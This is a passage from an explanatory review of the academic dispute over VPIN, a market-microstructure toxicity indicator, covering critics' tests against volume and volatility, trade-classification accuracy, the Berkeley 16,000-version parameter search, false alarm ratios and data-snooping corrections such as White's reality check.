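Andersen and Bondarenko also tried to reconstruct what someone watching TR-VPIN would have seen. Using only data up to 2:30, they plotted past readings against the average size of the price moves over the next one, 10 and 50 buckets. The VPIN readings from the last five days were somewhat high but well within the range of earlier ones. This was still true when they left out August 2008 to May 2009, which partly answers the worry that crisis days made VPIN's level on 6 May look ordinary. Trading volume and the VIX, the index of expected volatility, gave no clear warning on these charts either.

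### Did the VIX give a stronger warning?

The VIX was far below its crisis levels on 6 May, but Andersen and Bondarenko argue in their 2013 reply that the danger of a sudden disruption should appear as a sharp rise in the VIX relative to its recent past. They therefore divided the current VIX by its average over the previous 21 days, roughly a month of trading. If the VIX had averaged 20 and then rose to 30, this "normalised" VIX would be 1.5.

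At 2:00 p.m. on 6 May, the normalised VIX was close to its 99th percentile, while BV-VPIN was at about its 80th. TR-VPIN was closer to the VIX, at its 95.3rd percentile at 1:30 and its 98.5th at 2:30. Half an hour before the crash, then, a ratio that anyone could calculate from a public index looked at least as alarming as VPIN, which undermines the idea that only VPIN gave a warning.

Easley and colleagues regard VPIN and the VIX as complementary because VPIN is meant to capture a shorter-term risk. That is a reason to watch both, but it doesn't affect how rare VPIN's reading on 6 May was.

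The normalised VIX has some of the same weaknesses as VPIN. The critics chose it after the crash, and they report its percentile among all readings without counting the earlier days when it was as high. They say they tried only one averaging period, which limits the scope for data snooping, and they don't propose the normalised VIX as a measure of toxicity. It may have risen simply because investors were worried about Greek debt, and the same worry could have raised VPIN by making trading heavier and prices more volatile.

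## Did VPIN add anything to volume and volatility?

VPIN probably added nothing to volume and volatility, at least in the market with the best evidence. Heavy trading and large price moves both raise VPIN through its formula, even when buying and selling are balanced. They also tend to persist for hours or days, so VPIN can forecast volatility without detecting informed traders. When Andersen and Bondarenko added ordinary measures of volume and volatility to their forecasts for the E-mini, VPIN's contribution fell to about zero or turned negative. VPIN's developers reply that the critics misjudge what its trade labels are for, and two later studies give them some support on that point.

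### Why heavy trading raises VPIN

VPIN groups trades into buckets of fixed volume, but TR-VPIN labels them in one-minute bars, counting each bar as all buying or all selling. When trading speeds up, a bucket fills in fewer minutes and contains fewer bars, so buying and selling bars are less likely to cancel out.

Andersen and Bondarenko give the example of a bucket of 1,000 contracts that takes six minutes to fill. Its bars hold 100, 200, 200, 300, 100 and 100 contracts. The tick rule labels the first three as buying and the last three as selling, so each side has 500 contracts and the imbalance is 0. Speeding up the same trades, at the same prices, changes the imbalance. At twice the speed, they fall into three bars of 300, 500 and 200 contracts, and the imbalance is 0.40. At four times the speed it is 0.60. At six times the speed the whole bucket is a single bar, and the imbalance is 1.

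The imbalance doesn't rise at every step (at three times the speed it happens to return to 0), but it rises on average. To measure the average effect, the critics replaced the labels with coin tosses. Suppose a bucket has Q bars of equal size, and a coin decides whether each one counts as buying or selling. If i bars come up as buying, the imbalance is |Q − 2i| / Q. There are 2^Q equally likely sequences, and C(Q, i) of them have exactly i buying bars, where C(Q, i) is the number of ways to choose i bars out of Q. The expected imbalance is therefore

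F(Q) = (1 / 2^Q) × Σ C(Q, i) × |Q − 2i| / Q, summed over i from 0 to Q

With four bars there are 16 sequences. In two of them all the bars agree, for an imbalance of 1. In eight, the bars split three to one, for an imbalance of 0.5, and in the other six they split evenly. The average is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 + 6 × 0) / 16, or 0.375. Andersen and Bondarenko prove that for any even Q the sum reduces to

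F(Q) = Q! / (2^Q × (Q/2)! × (Q/2)!)

An odd number of bars gives the same result as the even number just below it. The table shows some values.

| Equal bars in the bucket | Expected imbalance from coin tosses |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.144 |
| 16 | 0.196 |
| 8 | 0.273 |
| 4 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.000 |

If trading becomes four times as fast and the number of bars per bucket drops from 16 to 4, the expected imbalance nearly doubles, from 0.196 to 0.375, even though the labels contain no information. For large Q, the formula is close to √(2 / πQ), so dividing any large bar count by four also nearly doubles the expected imbalance. In practice, an E-mini bucket contains eight or nine bars on average during regular trading hours, but the number ranges from 1 to 30.

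Real bars also differ in size, which raises the imbalance further. If one bar holds 90 per cent of a bucket and another holds the rest, coin tosses give an average imbalance of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for two equal bars.

From about 2:10 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, no bucket contained more than three bars. Labelling those bars as buys or sells by coin toss would have given each bucket an average imbalance of at least 0.5. The critics' coin-toss versions of VPIN rose much as TR-VPIN did during and just after the crash, so TR-VPIN's labels are not needed to explain the spike.

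Long-term growth in trading has the same effect as a busy afternoon. *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) covers the E-mini from February 2006 to March 2011, when its average daily volume roughly doubled. A bucket of 36,500 contracts took 22 minutes of regular trading to fill in the quietest month and 4.5 minutes in the busiest. By the formula above, that change would raise the coin-toss imbalance from about 0.17 to 0.375. Andersen and Bondarenko therefore set each day's bucket at a fiftieth of the average daily volume over the previous month. With this correction, the highest BV-VPIN reading in the sample came on 27 February 2007, when the S&P 500 fell 50 points. About twice a month, BV-VPIN reached the level it had at 2:30 on 6 May 2010.

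Heavy trading may still be a warning sign because, as the critics accept, toxic orders could themselves make trading faster. But anyone can see trading volume without calculating VPIN, so VPIN helps a forecaster only if it adds information that volume doesn't provide.

### Price changes on both sides of the forecast

BV-VPIN avoids the all-or-nothing labels, but it infers buying and selling from the size of price changes, without using data on who started each trade. A price rise of one standard deviation gives a bar an imbalance of 0.68, and a rise of two gives 0.95.

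Volatile markets therefore produce large imbalances automatically. Andersen and Bondarenko calculated how often this would happen if price changes were normally distributed with a spread that varied over time. At the usual volatility, half of all bars have an imbalance above 0.5 and a tenth have one above 0.9. If volatility doubles, these shares rise to 74 and 41 per cent. At five times the usual volatility, about three-quarters of bars exceed 0.9, and the bulk rule starts to behave like the tick rule.

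The two effects multiply. If the labels are random, the typical imbalance of a bucket (the square root of its average square) is

√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_Q²) × s

where the w's are the bars' shares of the bucket's volume and s is the typical imbalance within one bar. The first factor grows when trading is fast, because there are fewer bars, and the second grows when prices move a lot. Volume and volatility usually rise together, so BV-VPIN can jump in a turbulent market even if neither side dominates.

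Volatility persists, so a market with large price moves this hour will probably have large moves in the next hour too. Because BV-VPIN summarises recent price moves, it is bound to have some success in predicting volatility. Both sides of the dispute report that it does, but they disagree about why.

The critics had written up their analysis of trading speed before the developers introduced the bulk rule, so they could test their explanation on a measure they had not seen. The explanation held for the new measure too. With one-minute bars, BV-VPIN had a correlation of 0.80 with daily trading volume and 0.56 with the VIX, compared with 0.62 and 0.24 for TR-VPIN.

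The explanation also implies that the imbalances from BV-VPIN should follow the daily pattern of volume and volatility, which are high when the US share market opens and closes and lower around midday. The critics found this U-shape in the imbalances, and found it again when they replaced the labels with coin tosses. The true imbalances, which they calculated from more detailed records, were flat for most of the trading day, with a jump at the opening and a spike just before the close.

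### Forecasts with volume and volatility included

If the labels in TR-VPIN contain information about future volatility, TR-VPIN should forecast it better than a version with labels assigned by coin toss, but it did worse. The table shows the percentage of variance in the size of later E-mini price moves that each of several measures explained on its own between January 2008 and July 2010.

| Measure used alone | Next bucket | Next 50 buckets |
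|---|---|---|
| TR-VPIN | 2% | 8% |
| Coin-toss VPIN | 8% | 27% |
| Trading volume over the past day | 9% | 34% |
| BV-VPIN | 11% | 39% |
| VIX | 21% | 78% |

By itself, TR-VPIN had a clear positive relation with volatility. Its coefficient for the next bucket was 0.49, so when TR-VPIN was 0.1 higher, the next price move was about 0.05 percentage points larger on average. The coefficient fell to −0.15 when Andersen and Bondarenko added trading volume to the regression, and to −0.44 when they added the coin-toss version instead. Individual coefficients are unreliable when measures are this closely related, so the negative values may mean little. The explained variance is more reliable evidence, and adding TR-VPIN to volume raised it only from 8.9 to 9.1 per cent.

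TR-VPIN did slightly better against the VIX. In a regression with only those two measures, its coefficient was still positive (0.17) and statistically significant, but it raised the explained variance by just 0.3 percentage points. When the regression also included the coin-toss version, TR-VPIN's coefficient fell to −0.01. The little that TR-VPIN added to the VIX seems to have come from trading speed.

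BV-VPIN is a stronger candidate because it forecast better than volume. According to Andersen and Bondarenko, VPIN's developers cited this result as evidence of its superiority. The critics reply that BV-VPIN should at least beat an uninformative version, and that the VIX explained about twice as much. But the VIX isn't the ideal comparison, since it reflects expected volatility over a month. If BV-VPIN mostly repeats recent price moves, the natural benchmark is realised volatility, which measures how much the price has moved over the past hour or day.

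The critics made that comparison in their five-year study. They made forecasts for the next five minutes and the next day, updating both every five minutes during regular trading hours.

| Measure in the forecast | Relation with later volatility | Explained, next 5 minutes | Explained, next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| BV-VPIN | Positive | 10% | 12% |
| BV-VPIN, adjusted for recent volatility | Positive | Under 1% | Under 1% |
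| VPIN with true labels | Negative | 20% | 33% |
| Trading volume | Positive | 33% | 48% |
| VIX | Positive | 48% | 78% |
| Realised volatility | Positive | 61% | 82% |
| Realised volatility and BV-VPIN | BV-VPIN: none | 61% | 82% |

In the five-minute forecast, BV-VPIN had a coefficient of 0.22 on its own and 0.00 once Andersen and Bondarenko included realised volatility. Adding BV-VPIN to the regression with realised volatility left the explained variance at 61.35 per cent. The adjusted version of BV-VPIN also suggests that its forecasting power came from volatility. This version divides each price change by an estimate of the past week's volatility instead of the average for the whole sample, and that change alone removed nearly all of the forecasting power.

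An average over five years could hide a signal that appears only when VPIN is extreme, which is when its developers want people to use it. To look for one, the critics split BV-VPIN into the part that could be predicted from realised volatility five minutes earlier and a remainder. Only the predicted part forecast the next day's volatility. They then let the remainder have a different effect whenever BV-VPIN was above its 99th percentile. The extra effect was positive but just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the explained variance rose from 81.97 to 82.00 per cent. There may be a small effect at the extremes, but hardly one large enough to justify closing a market.

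The percentages for every measure in the tables describe how well a regression fits the data used to estimate it, so none comes from a prospective test. The regressions also predict ordinary volatility, and a measure could in principle fail at that and still detect rare crashes. But if so, a measure's many successes with ordinary volatility would not be evidence that it detects crashes either.

### Why do the results reverse with smaller bars?

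The critics' other control removes the effect of trading speed by dividing each bucket into bars of equal volume. A bucket of 40,000 contracts always contains 40 bars of 1,000 contracts, or eight of 5,000, however fast people trade. If VPIN measures toxic orders, this control should make it less noisy. The control also fits the developers' own argument that market activity should be measured in volume rather than clock time.

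The sign of TR-VPIN's correlation with volatility, as measured by the VIX, depended on how trades were grouped. The correlation was 0.24 with one-minute bars, −0.21 with bars of 5,000 contracts, −0.40 with bars of 1,000 contracts, and −0.58 when each trade was labelled separately. None of these versions reached an unusual level on 6 May.

The developers had noticed the reversal too and blamed errors in labelling individual trades. If that were right, better labels would restore the positive relation. The five-year study tested this with records of every change in the best prices on offer. A trade at the lowest selling price must have been started by a buyer who accepted that price, and a trade at the highest buying price by a seller, so the critics could label more than 99.9 per cent of trading volume.

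VPIN calculated from these true labels had a correlation of −0.72 with the VIX and −0.62 with realised volatility. It also fell during the flash crash, when the developers' versions rose sharply. BV-VPIN with one-minute bars had a correlation of only 0.06 with this true version, compared with 0.55 for the coin-toss version, so price changes were a worse guide to the true imbalances than coin tosses were.

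Andersen and Bondarenko can explain part of the reversal. Traders use smaller orders in volatile markets, and the average trade size had a correlation of −0.79 with the VIX. In the second half of the sample, buying and selling also alternated more often when volatility was high. Shorter runs of buying and selling cancel out more completely within a bucket. The average run was more than 60 contracts long from noon to 2 p.m. on 6 May, but fell below 30 around the crash and afterwards.

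Sellers dominated that afternoon, but only by a small margin in each bucket. A running total of the signed imbalances, with buying as positive and selling as negative, shows selling pressure growing from about 1 p.m. VPIN misses this steady build-up because it ignores direction, so the signed total may describe what happened better. The critics don't propose it as a warning, because it follows the price so closely that it may only reflect a fall already under way.

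### The contest over labels

True labels exist only for markets with unusually good records, so researchers also compared the rules that people use in other markets. The tick rule in this comparison labels each trade separately, whereas the one in TR-VPIN labels a whole minute of trading at once.

| Market and level of comparison | Tick rule, single trades | Bulk rule |
|---|---|---|
| E-mini, each contract | 11.6% wrong | 23.2% wrong |
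| E-mini, totals for each bucket | 2.3% wrong | 8.3% wrong |
| NASDAQ shares | 9.2% wrong | 20.3% wrong |

The E-mini figures come from Andersen and Bondarenko, with one-minute bars for the bulk rule. Those for shares come from a 2012 draft of *Evaluating trade classification algorithms* (Chakrabarty, Pascual and Shkilko, 2015), which Andersen and Bondarenko cite. The draft covered hundreds of shares on one of NASDAQ's trading platforms, and its best version of the bulk rule had an error rate of 20.3 per cent. The developers were right that the bulk rule improved on their original method, which got 14.1 per cent of the E-mini's bucket totals wrong.

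Errors are much lower for bucket totals than for individual trades because many mistakes cancel out. Suppose a bucket contains four buys and four sells, and a rule misclassifies two of each. The totals are still four buys and four sells. VPIN uses only the totals, so their error rate is the relevant one.

The developers' early evidence for the bulk rule relied on an unfair comparison, as Andersen and Bondarenko point out. A 2012 paper by the developers compared the tick rule's error for single trades (13.6 per cent) with the bulk rule's error for larger blocks (12.4 per cent with two-minute bars and 10.0 per cent with bars of 8,000 contracts). The tick rule's errors would also have cancelled out over larger blocks.

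The NASDAQ study is particularly useful because it comes from neither side of the VPIN dispute. Its draft found similar results in 2005 and 2011, which is evidence that faster trading had not made the tick rule obsolete. In the draft, VPIN correctly identified 91 to 93 per cent of toxic events when based on the tick rule, compared with 64 to 70 per cent when based on the bulk rule. In the published article, Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the tick rule did better for shares of all sizes, including the most heavily traded. Tuning the bulk rule improved it, but the tick rule still did better.

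For VPIN, the timing of the errors matters more than their average rate. Both groups of researchers found that the bulk rule became less accurate when markets were more active. On 6 May its accuracy fell sharply just before the crash. Errors that grow with volatility make VPIN rise with volatility. Andersen and Bondarenko (2015) conclude in *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity and Early Warning Signals*, the published version of the five-year study, that this is the only reason BV-VPIN predicts volatility.

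The developers argue that the bulk rule should be judged by how well it detects informed trading, so a high error rate in labelling trades is no great objection. An informed trader can post her own offer and wait for someone to accept it. The other party then counts as having started the trade, so even a perfect record of who started each trade would mislabel her. This is a better reply than the claim that single trades are too noisy to label. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2015), in *Discerning Information from Trade Data*, accordingly ask how best to discern "trading intentions". The critics answer that nobody has another standard for accuracy, and that the developers themselves had measured accuracy against the true labels.

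Panayides, Shohfi and Smith (2019), in *Bulk volume classification and information detection*, tested the bulk rule on European share data from two trading venues, with records of who started each trade. The bulk rule was less accurate at identifying who started trades than versions of the traditional rules that also work on blocks of trades. But of the methods they compared, only the bulk rule's estimates of buying and selling were related to their indirect measures of informed trading.

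That result supports the developers' argument about what the labels are for, but it is weaker evidence that VPIN works as a warning. The bulk rule is calculated from price changes, and informed trading moves prices, so the rule could be related to informed trading simply because it reproduces the price changes. In that case, it would add nothing for a forecaster who already has those price changes.

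### Later tests in other markets

Most of the evidence so far comes from one futures contract. Abad, Massot and Pascual (2018), in *Evaluating VPIN as a trigger for single-stock circuit breakers*, tested a use closer to the one VPIN's developers proposed, which was helping an exchange decide when to halt trading in a share. High readings rarely coincided with an abnormal shortage of willing buyers and sellers, and only very occasionally preceded a price move large enough to cause an actual halt.

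Abad and colleagues also divided the halts by whether VPIN had marked them as toxic. Trading was more difficult around the toxic halts, and orders affected the price differently, as the theory predicts. But these differences tended to disappear once they controlled for realised volatility before the halt. The critics had found the same pattern in the E-mini, while this study used shares and a target event closer to a crash. Pascual also worked on the NASDAQ labelling study, so the two papers are not fully independent of each other, though both are independent of VPIN's developers and its main critics.

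Kang, Kwon and Kim reached a more favourable conclusion in *Flow Toxicity of High Frequency Trading and Its Impact on Price Volatility* (2020). Using transaction data for KOSPI 200 futures in Korea, they found that VPIN measured toxicity well and predicted short-term volatility effectively. High-frequency trading was associated with lower VPIN and volatility in normal times, and with higher levels of both in periods of stress. The study shows that VPIN's relation with volatility is not limited to the E-mini. However, the critics' explanation also predicts that relation, because volume and volatility persist in Korea too. The two explanations could be separated only by testing whether adding VPIN to realised volatility improves the forecast.

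Kang and colleagues also defend the bulk rule. The traders it identifies as starting a trade got better prices than those who actually started it, as one would expect if the rule finds informed traders. Part of this advantage may come from the rule itself, which counts most of a bar's volume as buying only if the price has risen by the end. Its "buyers" will therefore often have paid less than the closing price. How much this matters depends on which price the comparison uses.

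A similar issue arises in some cryptocurrency markets, where traders deal with an automated pool that quotes a price by formula and must accept every order. When prices move elsewhere, the pool's price can stay out of date for several seconds, and faster traders profit at the pool's expense. In *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026) studied four such pools, which exchange ether for a digital dollar, from June to August 2026. The paper does not test VPIN, but it uses a related measure of how far buying and selling offset each other.

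Adadurov and colleagues compare their measure with a randomised version, much as Andersen and Bondarenko did with coin tosses. They treat the result only as an upper limit on informed trading, because a trader with no special information can make the flow look one-sided over a short interval by splitting a large order into pieces. They measure the pool's losses from stale prices directly, using the prices traders received, instead of inferring them from an imbalance. Trades in the direction of the market's trend cost 0.11 percentage points less, relative to the current price elsewhere, than trades against it.

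### Where the dispute stands

The two sides still disagree. In their 2014 rejoinder, VPIN's developers describe the critics' work as "an analysis we never performed" and say that independent research refutes it. They rely partly on a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory search of 16,000 versions of VPIN. In October 2026, Adadurov and colleagues still presented the mechanical explanation as one the developers dispute.

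Both sides of the dispute accept that VPIN is correlated with later volatility. Andersen and Bondarenko note that even the developers' study found the tick rule more accurate than the bulk rule for the E-mini, though less decisively. The main open question is whether the bulk rule detects informed traders who post offers and wait. The European and Korean studies suggest that it might. If so, the rule would be useful for studying how information reaches prices.

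An early-warning indicator should improve on forecasts made from volume and volatility, and VPIN has not done so in the E-mini. Adding BV-VPIN to realised volatility did not measurably improve the forecast there, and the study of trading halts suggests the same for shares. VPIN's developers could answer this by showing, on new data, that it improves a forecast that already includes volume and realised volatility. Until someone shows this, those two measures are better and simpler for an exchange that wants to know whether its market is becoming dangerous.

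## Did a search over 16,000 versions of VPIN show that it works?

The search showed that VPIN can predict when a futures market will be more volatile than average, which is far easier than warning of a crash. In *A Big Data Approach to Analyzing Market Volatility*, Wu, Bethel and colleagues (2013) calculated VPIN in 16,000 ways for 94 futures contracts. With the best settings, only 7 per cent of its alarms were false, and a later study cut the figure to about 2 per cent. But neither team tested its chosen settings on new data or compared VPIN with a simpler predictor. Andersen and Bondarenko got even fewer false alarms from current volatility alone, at least for one contract.

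### What the search did

Wu and colleagues are computer scientists and mathematicians at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Their data covered about 3 billion trades from January 2007 to July 2012, in markets ranging from share indices and oil to lumber and orange juice. Their main aim was to show that it was practical for regulators to monitor markets this way, and a single 32-core computer finished the search in under 20 hours.

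They split volume into buying and selling with the bulk rule, but used bars of equal volume instead of one-minute bars. Each bucket held 30 bars. That left six settings to vary.

| Setting | Values tried | What it defines |
|---|---|---|
| Price assigned to each bar | Closing, average, median, and volume-weighted versions of the last two | Indicator |
| Buckets per day | 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 | Indicator |
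| Stretch of trading that VPIN averages | 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 days | Indicator |
| Curve that turns price changes into buying and selling | Normal, or one of four with fatter tails | Indicator |
| Threshold | Eight levels from 0.9 to 0.999 | Alarm |
| Window after the alarm in which volatility counts | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 day | Target event |

Multiplying the numbers of choices gives 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 8 × 4 = 16,000 combinations. A "day" here means an average day's trading volume, so it passes more quickly when trading is heavy.

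For each combination, Wu and colleagues calculated the share of alarms that were false on each contract and averaged it over the 94 contracts. This average was about 20 per cent for the median combination and 7.1 per cent for the best. Much of the improvement came from raising the threshold. The averages in this table are calculated from the gaps they report.

| Threshold | Average of the 2,000 combinations | Best combination |
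|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 34% | 27% |
| 0.99 | about 12% | 7% |
| 0.999 | about 21% | 8% |

The ratio rises again at 0.999 partly because Wu and colleagues gave a contract with no alarms a score of 100 per cent, so that an indicator could not rank best by never raising an alarm. At 0.99 the average combination already scored about 12 per cent. This counts in VPIN's favour, because the low figure doesn't depend on one lucky choice of settings.

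However, Wu and colleagues chose the settings and scored them on the same 67 months, with no data held out. They acknowledged that the best combination of settings might not be the best for other data. They also based bucket sizes on each contract's average volume over the whole period, so VPIN values depended partly on trading that hadn't happened yet.

### What counted as a false alarm?

The Berkeley papers call their measure a "false positive rate", but it is a false alarm ratio. It doesn't show how many volatile periods VPIN missed, and neither paper gives a hit rate.

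Wu and colleagues judged each alarm by the largest percentage change from any price to a later one in the window that followed. This is a sensible way to measure a crash that quickly reverses, because comparing only the first and last prices can miss it. By their figures, the E-mini fell more than 6 per cent after 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010 but ended the session only 0.5 per cent below its 2:32 level.

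They then drew 10,000 random windows of the same length and averaged their largest price moves, separately for rises and falls. They counted an alarm as correct if the move that followed it was bigger than the average for its direction. The target event was therefore a larger-than-average price move, whether or not the market broke down.

Neither paper reports how many of the random windows would have passed this test. The share was probably below half, because a few enormous moves pull an average up. If the sizes of the moves follow a lognormal curve, the share above the average is

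1 − Φ(s / 2)

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the sizes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 40 per cent for s = 0.5 and 31 per cent for s = 1. On those assumptions, alarms at random times would have a false alarm ratio of 60 to 70 per cent, so VPIN clearly beat chance.

The same assumptions imply that, with windows of a tenth of a day, the target event happened three or four times on an average day, whereas a crash like that of 6 May 2010 happened once in the whole period.

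The engineer in the blackout example could also lower her false alarm ratio by choosing a more common target event. The ratio was 83 per cent, but 40 of her 47 alarms came on evenings with a heat forecast. If those forecasts were right and she counted alarms on hot evenings as successes, the ratio would drop to 7 / 47, or 15 per cent. The town would be no better protected against blackouts, because the indicator and threshold would be the same.

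The share of false alarms depends heavily on the target event. Wu and colleagues list 36 VPIN alarms for the E-mini at a threshold of 0.99. These fell on 28 days, of which 21 were between 29 September and 20 November 2008, during the financial crisis, and one was 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash. If the target event were a flash crash, at least 27 of the 28 alarm days (96 per cent) would be false alarms.

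Many of the other days on the list may have been dangerous too. Wu and colleagues match them with news such as a 778-point fall in the Dow and the downgrading of US government debt. But they matched the news to the alarms afterwards, and a list of dates doesn't show whether an alarm came before or after the day's bad news. Price moves in October 2008 were also so large that an alarm at almost any moment would probably have counted as correct.

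### How the figure fell to 2 per cent

In *Parameter Analysis of the VPIN (Volume synchronized Probability of Informed Trading) Metric*, Song, Wu and Simon (2014) replaced the fixed list of settings with an optimisation program. The program tries a combination of settings, moves to nearby ones that score better, and sometimes jumps further away in case there are better ones there. Its two best results were 2.44 and 2.58 per cent. Song and colleagues recommended the settings that produced the second, which gave more alarms and took less computing. As in the first study, they held out no data.

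The table compares that version with the best one from the first search. The times in minutes are rough estimates, calculated as if trading were spread evenly over the E-mini's regular session of six and three-quarter hours.

| | First search | Recommended after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm ratio | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Stretch of trading that VPIN averages | 1 day | 0.048 day (about 19 minutes) |
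| Window in which volatility counts | 0.1 day (about 40 minutes) | 0.0089 day (under 4 minutes) |

The recommended version uses about 20 minutes of trading to predict whether the next four minutes will be more volatile than usual. Volatility seldom changes much within a few minutes, so a shorter window makes the target event easier to predict, though not necessarily more common. Correct predictions about the next four minutes are no evidence for the developers' claim that VPIN gave two hours' warning before the flash crash.

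Song and colleagues also measured how much each setting affected the score. When they varied all the settings widely, the stretch of trading that VPIN averages mattered most. But the length of the window accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in the range with the shortest windows, and about 70 per cent in another range around their best results. So near the best settings, the score depended mainly on how the target event was defined, and the program could lower the score by changing that definition.

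The first study also gives every contract equal weight in its average, while the second pools all the alarms. This difference probably explains little of the improvement, because the pooled figure was still between 6 and 8 per cent with settings close to the earlier ones.

The program reached very different settings from different starting points, and most of them had false alarm ratios between 3 and 5 per cent once the wider jumps were allowed. Song and colleagues concluded that they had not found the true optimum, but they advised users to keep the averaging stretch "very close to 0.0478" of a day because a small change could make a drastic difference. Only new data could show whether such a precise value reflects how markets work or an accident of those 67 months.

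According to Andersen and Bondarenko, so many settings do well because a search for the fewest false alarms favours versions of VPIN that resemble current volatility. The search does not require the chosen version to match the true imbalance between buyers and sellers.

### Does current volatility do better?

Andersen and Bondarenko tested this explanation by repeating the exercise without VPIN. They calculated the E-mini's realised volatility for each day in the standard way and raised an alarm when it exceeded a chosen percentile. They counted an alarm as false if subsequent daily volatility was no higher than the sample average. They did not tune any settings.

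| Percentile that triggers an alarm | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|
| 70th | 10.8% |
| 80th | 3.0% |
| 90th | 1.2% |
| 95th | 0% |
| 99th | 0% |

Raising an alarm on the most volatile fifth of days gave a lower false alarm ratio than the best of the 16,000 versions of VPIN. The Berkeley team raised three technical objections in its reply, *Testing VPIN on Big Data* (Wu, Bethel and colleagues, 2014).

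Their first point was that the zeros came from dividing zero by zero, because no days had volatility above the 95th or 99th percentile. This can't be right if the percentiles come from the same data, since 5 per cent of days are above the 95th percentile by definition. In the table, a ratio of 1.2 per cent at the 90th percentile requires at least 80 alarms, because one false alarm among fewer than 80 would be a larger share. About half of the days with alarms, or at least 40, must have been above the 95th percentile, and about eight above the 99th. Eight days are too few to show much, and many of the 40 probably came from the same crisis, so the true ratio may well be above zero. But the figures of 3.0 and 1.2 per cent would still hold without the last two rows.

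The second objection, that the 7 per cent figure covers much more diverse contracts, is stronger. The E-mini had 478 million trades in the Berkeley data, while a small wheat contract had 33,000. Andersen and Bondarenko conceded that the other contracts might be harder to predict. Their test also measured volatility differently and looked a day ahead, whereas the best VPIN versions looked a tenth of a day ahead. The test therefore doesn't prove that current volatility would beat VPIN on all 94 contracts. The Berkeley team could have settled the question by running the same benchmark on their own data, since they had the price of every trade. Neither their reply nor the 2014 optimisation study includes that comparison.

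Finally, the Berkeley team objected that VPIN gives few alarms, with fewer than 20 per contract in 66 months at a threshold of 0.99. They were answering Andersen and Bondarenko's remark that readings above the 99th percentile would come about once every two days on average. But Andersen and Bondarenko's own count for the E-mini, which allows for clustering, was only about eight days a year. The Berkeley list has 28 days in 67 months, or five a year. The two counts use different versions of VPIN, and the Berkeley threshold is based on a lognormal curve fitted to the readings instead of their actual percentiles, but such alarms are infrequent in both.

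Giving few alarms is useful, but it isn't evidence of skill, because an analyst can make any indicator give fewer alarms by raising its threshold. The Berkeley alarm counts also rise quickly at lower thresholds. At a threshold of 0.9, VPIN gave about 40 alarms per contract with good settings and about 140 with average ones.

The two sides also argued about whether the Berkeley work was independent support for VPIN, as VPIN's developers had claimed. Andersen and Bondarenko pointed out that López de Prado was a research affiliate of the laboratory. Wu and colleagues replied that a CFTC commissioner had suggested the project in 2011, more than a year before López de Prado became an affiliate, and that López de Prado was not directly involved in the publications. But in their 2013 paper, they thank him for help they needed to start and finish the work, and Easley and O'Hara for comments on a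 draft. Such help is normal when one group implements another's method, and it doesn't show bias. Still, the study was less independent of VPIN's developers than the tests of trading halts and trade labels by Abad, Chakrabarty and their colleagues.

### How good can a worthless indicator look?

Data snooping means trying many versions of an indicator on the same data and reporting the best as if it were the only one tried. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares it to a newsletter scam. A swindler writes to 16,384 people, telling half of them that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week he drops everyone who received a wrong prediction and splits the rest in half again. After 14 weeks, one person has seen 14 correct predictions in a row and may be willing to pay for the next.

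The effect of a search is easy to calculate if the versions are independent and their scores follow a normal curve. If every version is worthless, each score differs from the average only by luck, typically by about one standard error. The table shows the expected score of the luckiest version.

| Worthless versions tried | Expected score of the best, in standard errors above average | Chance that at least one passes a 5 per cent significance test |
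|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | Almost 100% |
| 16,000 | 4.0 | Almost 100% |

The best score grows slowly with the number of tries, N, and for large N it is a little below √(2 ln N). The best of 16,000 worthless tries should therefore score about four standard errors above average, which would be very strong evidence if it came from a single test.

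But the 16,000 versions of VPIN were far from independent. Many differed only in how they assigned a price to each bar, and for the E-mini their alarms usually came within two hours of each other. If every pair of versions has the same correlation ρ, the expected best score is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent versions. At ρ = 0.9, the best of 16,000 would be only about 1.3 standard errors above average, the same as the best of about six independent versions.

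A rough calculation shows how far luck could have lowered the false alarm ratio in the Berkeley search. Suppose that VPIN was worthless, that 65 per cent of its alarms were false on average, and that all its alarms together carried as much information as 100 independent ones. (The real number of alarms was much larger, but a crisis sets off alarms in many contracts at once.) The standard error would be √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or 4.8 percentage points. The best of 16,000 independent versions would still have a false alarm ratio of about 46 per cent, so data snooping alone can't explain a ratio of 7 per cent.

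Searching over many versions could explain the difference between the average and the best version at a threshold of 0.99. If all 2,000 versions had a true ratio of 12 per cent, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, and we would expect the best of just ten independent tries to score about 7 per cent. The persistence of volatility better explains the rest of VPIN's success, because it would give even an average version far fewer false alarms than chance.

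### White's reality check

White's method tests whether the best version found in a search beats a benchmark by more than luck would allow. It works as follows.

1. Choose a measure of forecasting success. For each version and each period, record how much better the version did than the benchmark.
2. Average these differences over time and find the version with the largest average.
3. Create an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive periods at random from the real one. The blocks preserve the way that volatile periods follow each other. Every version uses the same blocks, which also preserves the correlations between versions.
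4. Work out each version's average in the artificial history and subtract its average in the real one. This removes any real advantage and leaves only the effect of luck. Record the largest result among all the versions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which luck alone did at least as well as the real winner.

The method compares the largest √n f̄ₖ across versions with the distribution of the largest √n (f̄ₖ* − f̄ₖ), where f̄ₖ is version k's average advantage over n periods and f̄ₖ* is its average advantage in an artificial history. Suppose the best version of VPIN beats the benchmark by 0.02, and luck produces an advantage at least that large in 300 of 1,000 artificial histories. The p-value is 0.30, so the result isn't convincing. The same advantage might have seemed significant if the analyst had tested only the best version and ignored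 the search.

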